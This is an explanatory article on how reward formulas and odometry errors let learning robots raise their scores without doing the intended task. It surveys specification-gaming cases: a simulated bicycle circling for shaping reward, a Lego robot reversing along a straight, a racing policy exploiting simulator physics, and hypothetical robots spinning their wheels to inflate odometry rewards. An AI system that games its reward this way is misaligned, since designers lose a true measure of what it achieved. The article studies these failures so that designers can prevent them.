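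In two dimensions, even position noise that averages zero increases the average measured distance to the goal. For example, an error in any direction makes a robot standing on the goal appear farther away. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m along each axis, the mean apparent distance is about 0.63 m at the goal and about 1.14 m at an actual distance of 1 m. At 5 m, the excess is only 2.5 cm. The last metre of the approach therefore yields an average reward of about 0.51 instead of 1. With a wheel penalty of 0.1 per metre, this slightly distorts the best policy, which stops about 8 cm short of the goal because going closer would add less reward than the penalty subtracts.

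The same bias distorts a distance-travelled reward far more. Ranacher, Brunauer and colleagues (2015) prove in *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are* that random position errors lengthen the measured distance between two points on average, for almost any distribution of errors. The effect is largest when the points are close together. For a parked robot with 0.5 m of independent noise per axis, successive position readings are on average 0.89 m apart, so after 100 further readings the measured distance travelled averages 89 m. A distance-to-goal reward doesn't accumulate this error because the intermediate readings cancel.

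Real satellite errors are less erratic. Ranacher and colleagues left a receiver at a known spot for about six hours and found that readings taken within a few minutes of each other had similar errors. Such errors largely cancel when one position is subtracted from the next, so the parked robot's 89 m is close to a worst case.

### Errors the robot can increase

Timor and colleagues also consider an error that depends on the state and the action. The average gradient then equals the true gradient plus the error's gradient, and more runs do not remove the error's gradient.

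In the sand example, let p be the probability that the robot chooses the sand. Without a bonus, its average true return is 8.8 × (1 − p), which falls from 8.8 to 0 as p goes from 0 to 1. The odometry error adds 9 × p, so the average proxy return is 8.8 + 0.2p, which rises with p. A learner that follows this slope ends up choosing the sand every time. Collecting more runs makes its estimate of the slope more precise but doesn't change the slope's direction. An error of equal size on both routes would have done no harm, because it would have left the difference between their returns unchanged.

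In that example, the robot chooses ground where its wheels slip, but it can also learn to make them slip on ground where it could drive normally. Suppose the time penalty is changed to 0.1 per second and the route is a firm, straight 10 m. If the robot drives gently at 0.5 m per second, its wheels grip, the trip takes 20 seconds, and the proxy and true returns are both 8.0. At full throttle, the wheels turn at 1 m per second, but half of that motion is slip. After 10 seconds, odometry shows that the robot has arrived, for a proxy return of 9.0, but it has covered only 5 m and its true return is 4.0. The time penalty, which designers add to discourage dawdling, gives spinning the wheels a higher proxy return than driving normally.

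Whether a real robot would find such a policy depends on how much it can control its own slip. *Online Learning Based Mobile Robot Controller Adaptation for Slip Reduction* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a robot's controller, with a reward that favours less slip. It infers slip from the difference between the velocity commanded at the wheels and the body's actual velocity. A reward based on wheel distance would give a learner with the same control over slip a reason to produce more of it, although the paper does not test this.

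Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalize this kind of error in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a "corruption function" turns the first into the second. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out in the shower and gives the maximum reading there. Assuming that the two rewards never differ by more than some small amount would make the problem easier, but they rejected that assumption because their own examples violate it. The sand violates it too, with an error of 9 on a scale that ends at 10.

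They say part of the difficulty is that an ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reading from the shower is corrupt, and the learner has no other reading to check it against. Their remedy is to let the learner observe a state's reward from elsewhere. If at most one place gives corrupt readings, the majority of three readings from different places is correct. The beacon does something loosely similar for the robot, because its signal does not depend on the slipping wheels. A second wheel encoder would not help, since both would count the same spin.

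### Picking the best of many runs

Errors that no robot can influence still inflate the score of whichever run comes out best, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose an engineer builds 100 controllers and gives each one a single timed test. Their true progress varies with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the odometry error varies independently with the same standard deviation. For normally distributed values, the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the real share of the winner's apparent advantage:

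real share = variance of true progress / (variance of true progress + variance of error)

If real progress and odometry error have equal variances, half of the best controller's lead over the average score is real. The best of 100 controllers will score about 3.5 m above average, of which about 1.8 m will be real. The best of 10 will score about 2.2 m above average, of which about 1.1 m will be real. Testing more controllers therefore increases both the real progress of the best scorer and the amount by which odometry overstates it.

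Economists call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) examined 55 papers that proposed decision policies and estimated their benefits with a model fitted to data. All but two used a method open to the curse. The usual defences, such as an accurate model or splitting the data into separate samples, did not remove it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that an optimiser can systematically exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model fits its training data very well.

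The half-and-half result does not cover the stuck robot, which logs many metres without moving. Its odometry error is unusually large and depends on its true progress. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* assumed that the error and the true value were independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that dependence does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare. It also gives an example in which extreme errors are common and optimising the measure too hard becomes harmful.

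Repeating the test separates luck from exploitation. If the best of the hundred controllers won partly by luck, its second score will probably drop from 3.5 m above average to about 1.8 m. A robot that has learned to drive into the sand will keep scoring 9.0, so an engineer who checks only whether the score repeats would find the sand policy more convincing. To detect the exploit, the engineer needs a measurement that does not come from the wheels.

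### Wrong rewards and wrong position readings

A robot's position estimate can feed into the reward formula during training, and the policy can also use it as an observation when choosing the next action. An error in the reward changes what the robot learns to do, while an error in the observations changes where a trained robot ends up.

In the earlier example of the sand and the detour, a robot trained in a simulator with exact rewards learns to take the detour. On a real floor with drifting odometry, it still takes the detour but stops half a metre from the goal because its position estimate is off by that much. A better sensor fixes this without retraining. A robot trained on odometry rewards learns to head for the sand, and fitting a better sensor afterwards would not by itself change that preference, so it needs retraining with a corrected reward.

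Datta and colleagues measured the effect of observation error in simulated robots. They trained the robots with rewards based on exact positions, but the robots had to estimate their own positions from camera images. To succeed, a robot had to issue a stop command within 0.2 m of the target. Even with no noise in the simulated motors, the robots succeeded in only 53.5 percent of episodes, compared with 94.8 percent for robots that had exact positions. The gap was smaller, 0.813 against 0.865, on a score that gives credit for partial progress along an efficient path. The robots had mostly learned to head toward the target, but they often stopped too far from it.

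Reward error is harder to isolate. Chen and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for the area of house they mapped, then measured the area they actually covered. When 10 percent position noise affected only the maps that trained robots used during testing, they covered 117.4 m². When the noise also affected the maps and rewards during training, they covered 98.9 m², 16 percent less. Chen and colleagues consider this loss minor, which fits the theory, since the noise averaged zero and the robots could not increase it. However, the comparison mixes two changes, because the policy also observed the noisy maps during training.

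Robots that learn outside a laboratory often use the same position estimate for both the reward and the arrival test. In *On Reward Shaping for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Botteghi, Sirmacek and colleagues (2020) computed both this way. They combined wheel odometry with laser readings because raw odometry gave a less accurate distance to the target. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a walking robot to dribble a ball into a goal. The robot's reward has the same parts as the constructed example: progress terms, small penalties for each step and for movement, and a bonus of 10 when the estimated ball position crosses the goal line. The estimate sometimes shows a goal when there was none, and they counted physical goals separately during evaluation.

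With a shared estimate, even harmless noise can become exploitable. The earlier robot, with 0.5 m of noise per axis, could exploit it if it collected its bonus and stopped as soon as one reading put it within 0.2 m of the goal. If it waits 1 m away, about 1 reading in 90 will do so by chance. With one independent reading per second and no time penalty, waiting a minute or two earns the bonus and avoids the wheel-use penalty for the last metre. The robot can't influence the noise, but it can check each reading and wait for a lucky one before stopping. Requiring several successful readings in a row would make this much harder if their errors were independent.

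## The simulated bicycle that rode in circles

Exact position readings would have removed every exploit in the constructed examples, because spinning wheels would no longer have counted as progress. But a reward for progress can fail even when the measurement is perfect. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a distant goal. The bicycle's exact position was available in the simulator, but it still rode in circles because the formula gave it reward for doing so.

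### Learning to balance, then to steer

Riding to a goal takes two skills. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the first, balancing. At each time step the learning program received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of that tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to lean. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In one training run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than 7 m. Across 40 separately trained programs, the bicycle fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

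Training a program this way doesn't favor any direction, which is fine if the task is only to balance. Some of the rewards in *CycleRL* (2026), which describes a bicycle controller trained in simulation for use on a real bicycle, don't favor a direction either. The controller is penalized for large or abrupt actions and rewarded for staying upright and for matching a commanded forward speed, both of which it could do while riding in circles.

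Randløv and Alstrøm then gave the bicycle a destination 1,000 m from its starting point. A program that has only just learned to balance will almost never reach it by chance, so they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology that means rewarding steps toward a behaviour the learner does not yet show. In their first experiments they rewarded the bicycle for riding toward the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The bicycle ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point.

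They explained that the bicycle circled because the reward function rewarded circling and because a bicycle is very stable when ridden in circles of a certain size. They eventually got the bicycle to the goal, using one neural network to balance it and another to steer, and warned that such reward functions need great care.

### A profit on every lap

Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. On a circle with a radius of 20 m, its distance to the goal falls by 40 m over one half of the lap and rises by 40 m over the other half. Each lap therefore earns 40 points, even though the bicycle ends where it started.

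Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. Circling at 40 points per lap earns the same after 25 laps, or about 3.1 km of riding, and each further lap adds another 40. A circle with a 50 m radius earns 100 points per lap and reaches 1,000 after ten laps, also about 3.1 km. If the bicycle also lost a point for each metre it moved away from the goal, each lap of the smaller circle would earn 40 − 40 = 0 points.

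Without discounting, circling forever therefore earns more than arriving. With discounting it may not, because the straight ride earns points about three times as fast. At 5 m per second, the trip to the goal takes 200 seconds. Even with no bonus for arrival, the straight ride beats endless circling if a reward loses more than about 0.2 percent of its value for each second of delay. A learner with that discount rate would do even better by riding most of the way and then circling next to the goal, unless the arrival bonus was worth more than all the future laps. So the reward formula alone may not explain why the bicycle circled near its starting point. The stability of the circles probably mattered too, since a bicycle that has barely learned to balance can find them easily, and they earn reward from the first lap.

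*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moved between street panoramas and counted as having arrived once it was within 100 m of its goal. Partial rewards began at 200 m and grew as the agent came closer, reaching half the full reward at 150 m. To stop the agent from circling the goal to collect them, the designers gave each partial reward only once per panorama, and only if the agent was getting closer.

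This rule limits the profit, since there are only so many panoramas near the goal. But the paper acknowledges that a longer route can still earn somewhat more than a shorter one. For example, a route with panoramas at 180, 160, 140 and 120 m collects 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2 times the goal reward before arriving, while a more direct route with panoramas at only 160 and 120 m collects 1.2 times the goal reward.

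### Potential-based shaping

A matching penalty for retreat cancels the reward from circling if there is no discounting. With discounting, circling still yields a small net reward, because the penalty for retreating comes after the reward for approaching and so counts for less. Suppose a robot 10 m from its goal moves five steps of 1 m toward it and then five steps back, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step. The rewards for the approach total 4.90 and the penalties for the retreat total 4.66, leaving a net reward of 0.24.

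Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a formula that removes this profit too. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number for every state the robot can be in. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward on top of the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ must be the learner's own discount factor. For a robot that has to reach a place, a natural potential is the starting distance to the goal minus the current distance, in metres. Without discounting, F is then the distance-to-goal reward.

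The theorem is that adding F does not change which policies are optimal. The proof uses the same cancellation as the undiscounted sum in the worked example. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the potentials of the states the robot passes through. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ₁ − Φ₀] + γ[γΦ₂ − Φ₁] + γ²[γΦ₃ − Φ₂] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ₁, the second subtracts it, and the later terms cancel in the same way. If the run never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, only −Φ₀ is left. The starting state is set before the robot makes any choice, so Φ₀ is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy that was best without it is still best.

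In the 10 m example, the five steps forward now earn 4.75 and the five steps back lose 4.75. Unlike the simpler reward, this one also subtracts 1 percent of the metres gained so far at each step. The deduction works like interest on a loan, in which the robot receives points for progress in advance and returns them with interest if it retreats. A bicycle that returns to its starting point after a lap earns exactly zero. A lap that begins and ends anywhere else earns the same as staying at that spot for the same length of time, so circling has no advantage there either.

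*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse to the theorem, showing that any added reward that does not come from a potential may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to such rewards. DeepMind (2020) gives a later example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the track, and the best policy under that reward was to go round in circles hitting blocks instead of finishing the race.

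### The last step of a run

The proof above applies to a run that never ends, but training runs end when the robot arrives, falls over or runs out of time. After T steps, γ^T times the potential of the final state is left uncancelled. This term depends on where the robot ended up, and therefore on its policy, so it can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) solves this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every run. With metres gained as the potential, the last step then cancels all the reward the robot has earned for progress.

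Rewarding progress is still useful because the earlier rewards show the learner which way to go. But the reason to arrive has to come from the task's own reward, such as a bonus at the goal.

Designers often don't take back the progress reward at the last step. *RL STaR Platform* (2020) describes a simulated rover that earns reward for moving closer to a waypoint and loses reward for moving away. The rover also receives a constant penalty at each time step and a penalty for turning, so circling loses points. The arrival bonus equals the reward for only half a metre of progress, so most of what the rover earns by arriving is progress reward. If the last step took that back, the small bonus might not outweigh the penalties for the trip, in which case the rover would do better to stay where it was.

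Letting the robot keep its progress reward does little harm when positions are exact, because the reward is higher for runs that end near the goal. But if progress is measured by odometry, keeping the reward brings back the problem with the sand.

### A potential computed from odometry

If the metres gained now come from wheel odometry, the robot may get two different potentials at the same spot because its wheels slipped between visits. The original theorem does not obviously cover this, since it assumes one fixed potential for each state.

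Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential can change over time. Their formula adds the time of each visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the robot reached the old state and t′ the time when it reached the new one. Each potential must be the one that applied when the robot visited that state. The sum then cancels as before, because each step subtracts the number that the previous step added. Some researchers had argued that a learner could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested their own result with random potentials that never stopped changing.

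Odometry error depends on what the robot has done as well as on the time. The original theorem also covers this if the state includes both the robot's actual position and its current position estimate. The estimate can be part of the state because the wheel counts determine how it changes. The potential is then a fixed function of this larger state, though it doesn't depend on the actual position. The cancellation holds for every possible run, so it doesn't matter that the robot can't observe its actual position.

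The odometry rewards therefore add the same total to every run, so the best policy depends only on the task's own reward. The table applies this, without discounting, to the earlier choice between 12 m of firm ground and 10 m of sand. The robot again receives a penalty of 0.1 per metre of wheel travel, and it earns a bonus of 5 when a beacon at the goal detects it.

| | Firm detour | Sand | Staying put |
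|---|---|---|---|
| Earned for measured progress | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Taken back at the end | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cost of wheel travel | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Beacon bonus | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | −1.0 | 0 |

The sand is now worse than not moving, whereas it earned 9.0 when the robot could keep its progress reward. The size of the odometry error makes no difference. When every route had 90 percent slip, the beacon bonus had to exceed 99. Now that the robot has to give back the progress reward, the bonus only has to exceed 10, the penalty for turning the wheels through 100 m.

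This has a drawback on firm ground, because the bonus now has to make up for the whole trip. The detour beats staying put only if the bonus exceeds 1.2, whereas before, any bonus above 0.2 made the detour beat the sand.

### When a correction brings back the circling

The condition about the time of each visit matters most when an outside reference occasionally corrects the robot's position estimate. Suppose odometry shows 4 m of progress, and the robot spins its wheels until it shows 6 m, earning 2 points. A position fix then returns the estimate to 4 m. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the next reward subtracts the old potential of 6 and adds the new potential of 4, so the robot loses the 2 points it earned.

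A designer might think this penalty unfair, since the robot has not moved backward, and remove it by leaving the jump out of the reward or recalculating the previous potential from the corrected position. In either case, the robot keeps its 2 points and can earn another 2 by spinning its wheels after each fix. As with the bicycle, the robot is rewarded for false progress and not penalized for losing it. The accurate position fixes make the loop possible, since each one removes the false 2 m and lets the robot gain it again.

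### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem is about which policy is best, but a learner may take a long time to find that policy, or never find it. Devlin and Kudenko describe an earlier result by Wiewiora that helps explain the effect on learning. Adding a fixed potential has the same effect as using that potential as the learner's first guess of each state's value. If the guess is good, the robot learns faster. If the guess is based on readings from slipping wheels, the robot starts with too high a value for the sand and must go without the bonus many times before its estimate comes down.

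Devlin and Kudenko show that this equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because a first guess cannot include later changes. A changing potential can keep affecting which actions the robot tries. For a single robot, this doesn't alter the best policy, but the standard proof that a learner eventually reaches that policy assumes that it tries every action in every state infinitely many times. A physical robot that spends most of its attempts stuck in sand tries far too few actions in far too few states to come close to meeting that assumption.

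The evidence for faster learning is also limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests such rewards on a simulated running humanoid, notes that earlier reports of faster learning came mostly from grid worlds and other systems with few variables. It adds that most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards, which the theorem does not cover.

The theorem also doesn't help when the task's own reward is wrong. If odometry decides when the robot has arrived, the sand route still scores 0.2 higher than the detour, with or without potential-based shaping.

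## Small robots scored on wheel speed, throttle or staying on a line

Many small robots do not estimate their position. Their designers score them on simpler readings, such as wheel speed, the throttle the controller applies, or whether a sensor detects a line on the floor. These readings are easy to get and usually accurate, but none of them depends on where the robot is heading. A robot with a high score may or may not get anywhere, depending on its surroundings and the rest of the scoring formula.

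### Khepera's three-part score

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) wanted a robot that would explore while avoiding obstacles. They used Khepera, a round robot 55 mm across with an encoder on each of its two wheels. Eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, detected nearby objects, and a small neural network turned the robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. The robot drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide.

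A genetic algorithm set the strengths of the network's connections. It started with 80 random networks, ran each one on the robot for 24 seconds, and bred the next 80 by mixing and randomly altering the networks, favouring those with high scores. Between runs, the robot drove at random for 5 seconds so that a network would not inherit a good or bad position from the one before. Each generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took almost three days. The score, called fitness, was

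fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds (counting direction), and i is the reading of whichever infrared sensor is most active. All three range from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a robot that gets zero for one of them gets zero overall. Each term blocks a different way of avoiding the task:

- V is zero if the robot stands still, which would otherwise be the safest way to avoid walls.
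- 1 − √Δv is zero if the robot spins on the spot at full speed. Most of the robots in the first generations rotated in place. The square root makes even slight turning expensive, since a Δv of 0.01 costs 10 percent of the score and a Δv of 0.04 costs 20 percent.
- 1 − i falls toward zero as the robot gets close to something its sensors can detect.

By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole corridor without hitting the walls or turning back. They never went faster than 48 mm per second, although they could reach 80. Floreano and Mondada explain that the robot read its sensors only every 0.3 seconds, so at higher speeds it would often have hit a wall before detecting it. At top speed it would have travelled 24 mm between readings, in a corridor that left it as little as 25 mm to spare.

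No term in the formula refers to a location. This did not matter in the corridor, because a robot that drives fast and fairly straight has to go round the loop. In an open room, a robot could get almost the maximum score by driving in a wide circle, as the simulated bicycle did, and the formula would not reward it for visiting any particular spot.

### An obstacle the sensors miss

The formula can also score a stuck robot higher than a moving one. Suppose a robot is pressed against an obstacle that reflects too little infrared light for its sensors to detect, and its wheels keep spinning on the floor at full speed. Then V is 1, Δv is 0 and i is 0, so the fitness is 1, the highest possible. A robot that drives freely but slows to 48 mm per second because of walls has a V of 0.6, so it scores at most 0.6.

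This depends on the wheels slipping. If the obstacle stalls the motors instead, the wheels stop, and both V and the score drop to zero. A wheel encoder can therefore reveal a stalled wheel but not a slipping one. Some robots cannot detect a stall either. *I Built a Terrible Roomba*, a hobbyist's account of a home-made robot vacuum cleaner, describes motors that gave no feedback when they stalled and a sonar sensor that worked poorly on cloth-covered furniture. The robot's software could not distinguish driving down a long hallway from pushing against a couch. The robot was not learning, but a score based on its motor commands would have been the same in both places.

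Floreano and Mondada did not see robots benefit from getting stuck. Khepera's wheels turn equally well in both directions, yet in every experiment the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners or fail to detect a sideways collision with a wall, and they soon died out. If their wheels had kept spinning with no sensor active, the formula would have given them high scores. Perhaps the motors stalled, or other sensors detected the walls. The corridor was so narrow that some sensors were slightly active most of the time, so a robot could rarely get stuck without a sensor reading lowering its score.

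The best robots also avoided unfamiliar objects, including some that absorbed light differently from the corridor walls. But these robots had evolved among walls they could detect. Someone would have to run the evolution itself among obstacles the sensors miss to find out whether the formula would produce robots that spin their wheels without moving.

### Scores measured on board and from outside

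Floreano and Mondada chose a score the robot could measure itself, so that it could learn in any environment without an outside observer. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, the field that breeds robot controllers in this way, later made such choices explicit. In *Evolutionary Robots* (2000), Floreano and Urzelai proposed a framework for describing and choosing fitness formulas. A book by Nolfi and Floreano from the same year distinguishes internal fitness, which uses only the robot's own sensors, from external fitness, which needs an observer with more precise information. Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* gives an example of external fitness based on the number of clusters a group of robots forms, which a single robot cannot count.

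An overhead camera could give Khepera an external score by measuring how far the robot had moved. A robot spinning its wheels against a dark obstacle would then score zero, but the camera would confine training to one room.

For designing adaptive robots, Nolfi and Floreano favour internal fitness combined with few explicit requirements, because it places fewer restrictions on what can evolve. That freedom is useful when the designer is curious about which behaviours will emerge, but when the designer wants the robot at a particular place, it also allows behaviours that raise the score without getting the robot there.

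But an internal measurement can be trustworthy if it depends on the robot physically being somewhere. In the later *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada relaxed constraints from the earlier experiment and evolved a Khepera that periodically returned to a battery charger. The evolved network developed its own internal map of the surroundings. The charger resembles the beacon in the sand example, because spinning the wheels elsewhere does not charge the robot.

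### Going backwards without a reverse command

A robot that follows a line needs only a sensor that detects whether it is still on the line, not an estimate of distance. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) tested programmable Lego robots for this purpose. The robot learned two tasks, with differing results, using an algorithm called Sarsa that ran on board. Sarsa estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows it and the action the robot takes next, even if that next action is a random move made to explore.

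*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that met the letter of their objective but not the intention, includes an entry contributed by Vamplew about a robot rewarded for staying on a track. The robot could only turn left, turn right or move forward, and it was supposed to follow the path round a curve. Instead it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns.

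The odometry formulas for a two-wheeled robot show how turns can add up to reversing. Suppose "turn left" runs the left wheel 2 cm backwards while the right wheel stands still. The robot's centre moves back 1 cm and its heading swings left. If "turn right" does the same with the right wheel, the centre moves back another 1 cm and the heading swings back. Each pair of turns therefore moves the robot back 2 cm, facing the way it started. If the turns had run both wheels equally in opposite directions, alternating them would have left the robot on the spot, so Vamplew's robot presumably turned by backing up one wheel more than it advanced the other. The robot could reverse by alternating turns even though "reverse" was not on its list of actions.

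Such a robot can stay on one straight indefinitely by going forward and then backing up. If it earns one point for each step on the line, shuttling earns as much as following the whole path perfectly. Any chance of losing the line on the curve then makes shuttling the better choice. Sarsa may have strengthened this preference, because its estimates include the effect of exploratory moves, and a random move on a curve is probably more likely to take the robot off the line than one on a straight. All of this could happen with an accurate sensor, because the sensor only measured whether the robot was on the line, and the designer wanted the robot to get round the track.

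One possible fix is to reward only forward moves made on the line. If a forward move covers 2 cm and a pair of turns loses 2 cm, shuttling earns one point every three actions. Following the path earns more if over a third of the actions are forward moves and the robot seldom loses the line. Potential-based shaping would remove all the reward from shuttling, but it requires measuring how far along the path the robot is, and a line sensor gives the same reading at every point on the line.

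### Full throttle on a simulated racetrack

Khepera's score used the measured speed of the wheels. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2025) instead rewarded a small car-like robot for its throttle, which is a command to the motor. They wanted the robot to explore unfamiliar places without a map, and first trained it to race round a simulated track. At each step, the policy received 170 distance readings covering the 120 degrees in front of the vehicle. It then chose a steering angle and a throttle T between 0 and 1, and the reward was T².

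The team had tried more elaborate rewards that also penalised collisions and driving near the track's edge, but these made the vehicle avoid the walls so strongly that its laps became slower. The simpler reward had no collision penalty, but the run ended when the vehicle touched the edge, so it could not collect any more reward. Without this rule, a vehicle pushing against a wall at full throttle would have earned the maximum reward at every step.

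Squared throttle can differ from forward speed, though Sivashangaran and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A vehicle that holds half throttle earns a quarter of the full reward, while one that alternates between full throttle and none, with the same average throttle, earns half. A vehicle at full throttle also earns the full reward even when something is slowing it down.

The policy did well in the simulator, which ran at 30 times real speed, but failed on the physical robot, which drove in zigzags. The policy had learned to exploit imperfections in the physics engine (the software that computes how simulated objects move) by rapidly switching the steering from side to side. A real robot's sensors and motors could not keep up.

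The reward had no steering term, so the switching could raise the total only by letting the vehicle hold more throttle or stay on the track longer. Perhaps the rapid steering slowed the simulated vehicle in corners while the throttle stayed high, so that it would earn the reward for speed while using its front wheels to brake. The paper does not test this. The throttle reading was exact, but the policy's actions exposed an error in the simulated physics.

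The revised reward was 5T² at most steps, and −2 at any step where the steering output jumped from one extreme to the other. At full throttle, each jump turned a reward of 5 into a penalty of 2. The policy took as long to train as before and still performed well in simulation, but it now also worked on the physical robot with no further training. It drove through a cluttered laboratory and between trees on a forest floor, and avoided pedestrians at 1 m per second.

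The program applies the penalty only when the product of the previous and current steering outputs is exactly −1. A swing from 0.9 to −0.9 gives −0.81 and incurs no penalty, and neither does going from full left to straight ahead to full right. A learner could in principle have switched to one of these patterns, but the successful drives on the real robot suggest that it did not, or not enough to matter.

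The racetrack contributed as much as the reward. Sivashangaran and colleagues also trained policies directly in a simulated 50 by 50 m area of trees and boulders, using a reward designed for exploration. One of them, trained with the same learning algorithm as the racing policy, learned to drive in circles in one part of the area, even though the reward penalized excessive steering. It covered 8 percent of the area, while a policy trained with a different algorithm covered 52 percent. The racing policy covered 88 percent, although it had never trained there and had a third as many training steps. On a track, as in Khepera's corridor, the walls make a fast vehicle cover new ground. The racing policy kept exploring without the walls, but driving in circles would have earned it just as high a reward.

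### Has a robot learned to spin its wheels for reward?

None of these robots is known to have raised an odometer-based reward by making its wheels slip. The first 52 entries in a 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, which run alphabetically from an aircraft-landing program to a soccer robot, include no such case. In one of several similar cases, simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred in 1994 exploited errors in the physics by twitching, which let them travel at unrealistic speeds. But they did change position in their simulated world, so their movement was measured correctly.

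The lack of such a case in the list is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Most of the entries concern simulations or games, which need no odometer. Krakovna, who introduced the list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, also limited it to behaviours that are clearly hacks rather than poor solutions. A robot that slips a little more after training than before would probably look like a poor driver. A robot that stands still with its wheels spinning is easy to notice, but the person watching might free it and restart the run without reporting it.

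The list's nearest entry about a physical robot is an anecdote from a tweet by Custard Smingleigh, who connected a neural network to a Roomba and rewarded it for speed, with a penalty for hitting the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, by one of the Roomba's designers, confirms that the standard program relies on switches in the front bumper to detect collisions. Khepera's backward drivers died out, whereas driving backwards apparently earned the Roomba more reward. The anecdote shows the effect of a missing collision sensor, but it can't serve as an example of wheel-spinning because Smingleigh doesn't mention how the program measured speed or whether the wheels ever slipped.

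The evidence for the exploit is therefore indirect. Mandve and Kant showed that a robot's encoder error can depend on how fast it enters a spin, and the controller described earlier learned to reduce slip, the opposite of the exploit. A direct test would need little equipment. A Khepera-sized robot could learn with encoder speed as its reward in a pen with a few obstacles too low for its sensors to detect, while an overhead camera recorded its actual movement without affecting the reward. If encoder distance kept rising during training while camera distance fell, and the robot spent more and more time against the obstacles, it would have learned to spin its wheels for reward.

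## Walking robots trained on their own speed estimate

A walking robot can estimate its speed from the motion of its legs, and several teams have used this estimate as the main reward for robots learning to walk on real ground. Like Khepera's wheel speed, the estimate relies on measurements of the robot's own moving parts, but a filter usually combines these with other sensor data, and some teams compared the result with outside tracking.

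### From joint angles to body speed

Sensors in each leg measure the joint angles and how fast they change. From these measurements and the lengths of the leg segments, software can compute the foot's position and velocity relative to the body. While the foot is still on the ground, the body moves at the same speed as the foot's motion relative to it, but in the opposite direction. For example, if the foot moves backward relative to the body at 0.5 m/s, the body is moving forward at 0.5 m/s. If the body is also rotating, the software allows for the part of the foot's relative motion that the rotation causes. This method is called leg odometry, and *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) calls zero foot velocity the method's "fundamental assumption".

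An accelerometer in the body gives a separate estimate of speed, because adding up acceleration over time gives speed, but the errors add up too. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) found that a speed computed from acceleration alone worked well at first but drifted from the true speed after a few seconds.

*OCELOT* (Girgin and Kilic, 2026) describes the usual way of combining the two in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the body's speed from the accelerometer and gyroscope. Whenever a foot is on the ground, the filter calculates how fast that foot would be moving over the ground if the prediction were right. The result should be zero, so if it is 0.1 m/s, the filter treats this as an error and adjusts the predicted speed to reduce it.

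These sensors can't determine the robot's absolute position or heading, so estimates of both drift, as they do in wheeled robots. Girgin and Kilic tested their filter on 29 walks by a four-legged robot, 2.4 km in all. On rocky ground, its error in path length was typically 1.8 percent, but its estimate of the final position was off by 16 percent of the distance. An older filter, which accepts any foot that carries more than a fixed load, was off by 85 percent on the same walks.

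### Feet that slide or swing

When a foot slides backward as the robot pushes off, the leg moves but the body doesn't follow, so the estimated speed is too high, as it is when a wheel spins. A foot that skids forward on landing makes the estimate too low. Mistaking a lifted foot for a planted one can be worse, because a lifted foot swings forward relative to the body, and leg odometry registers this as the body moving backward.

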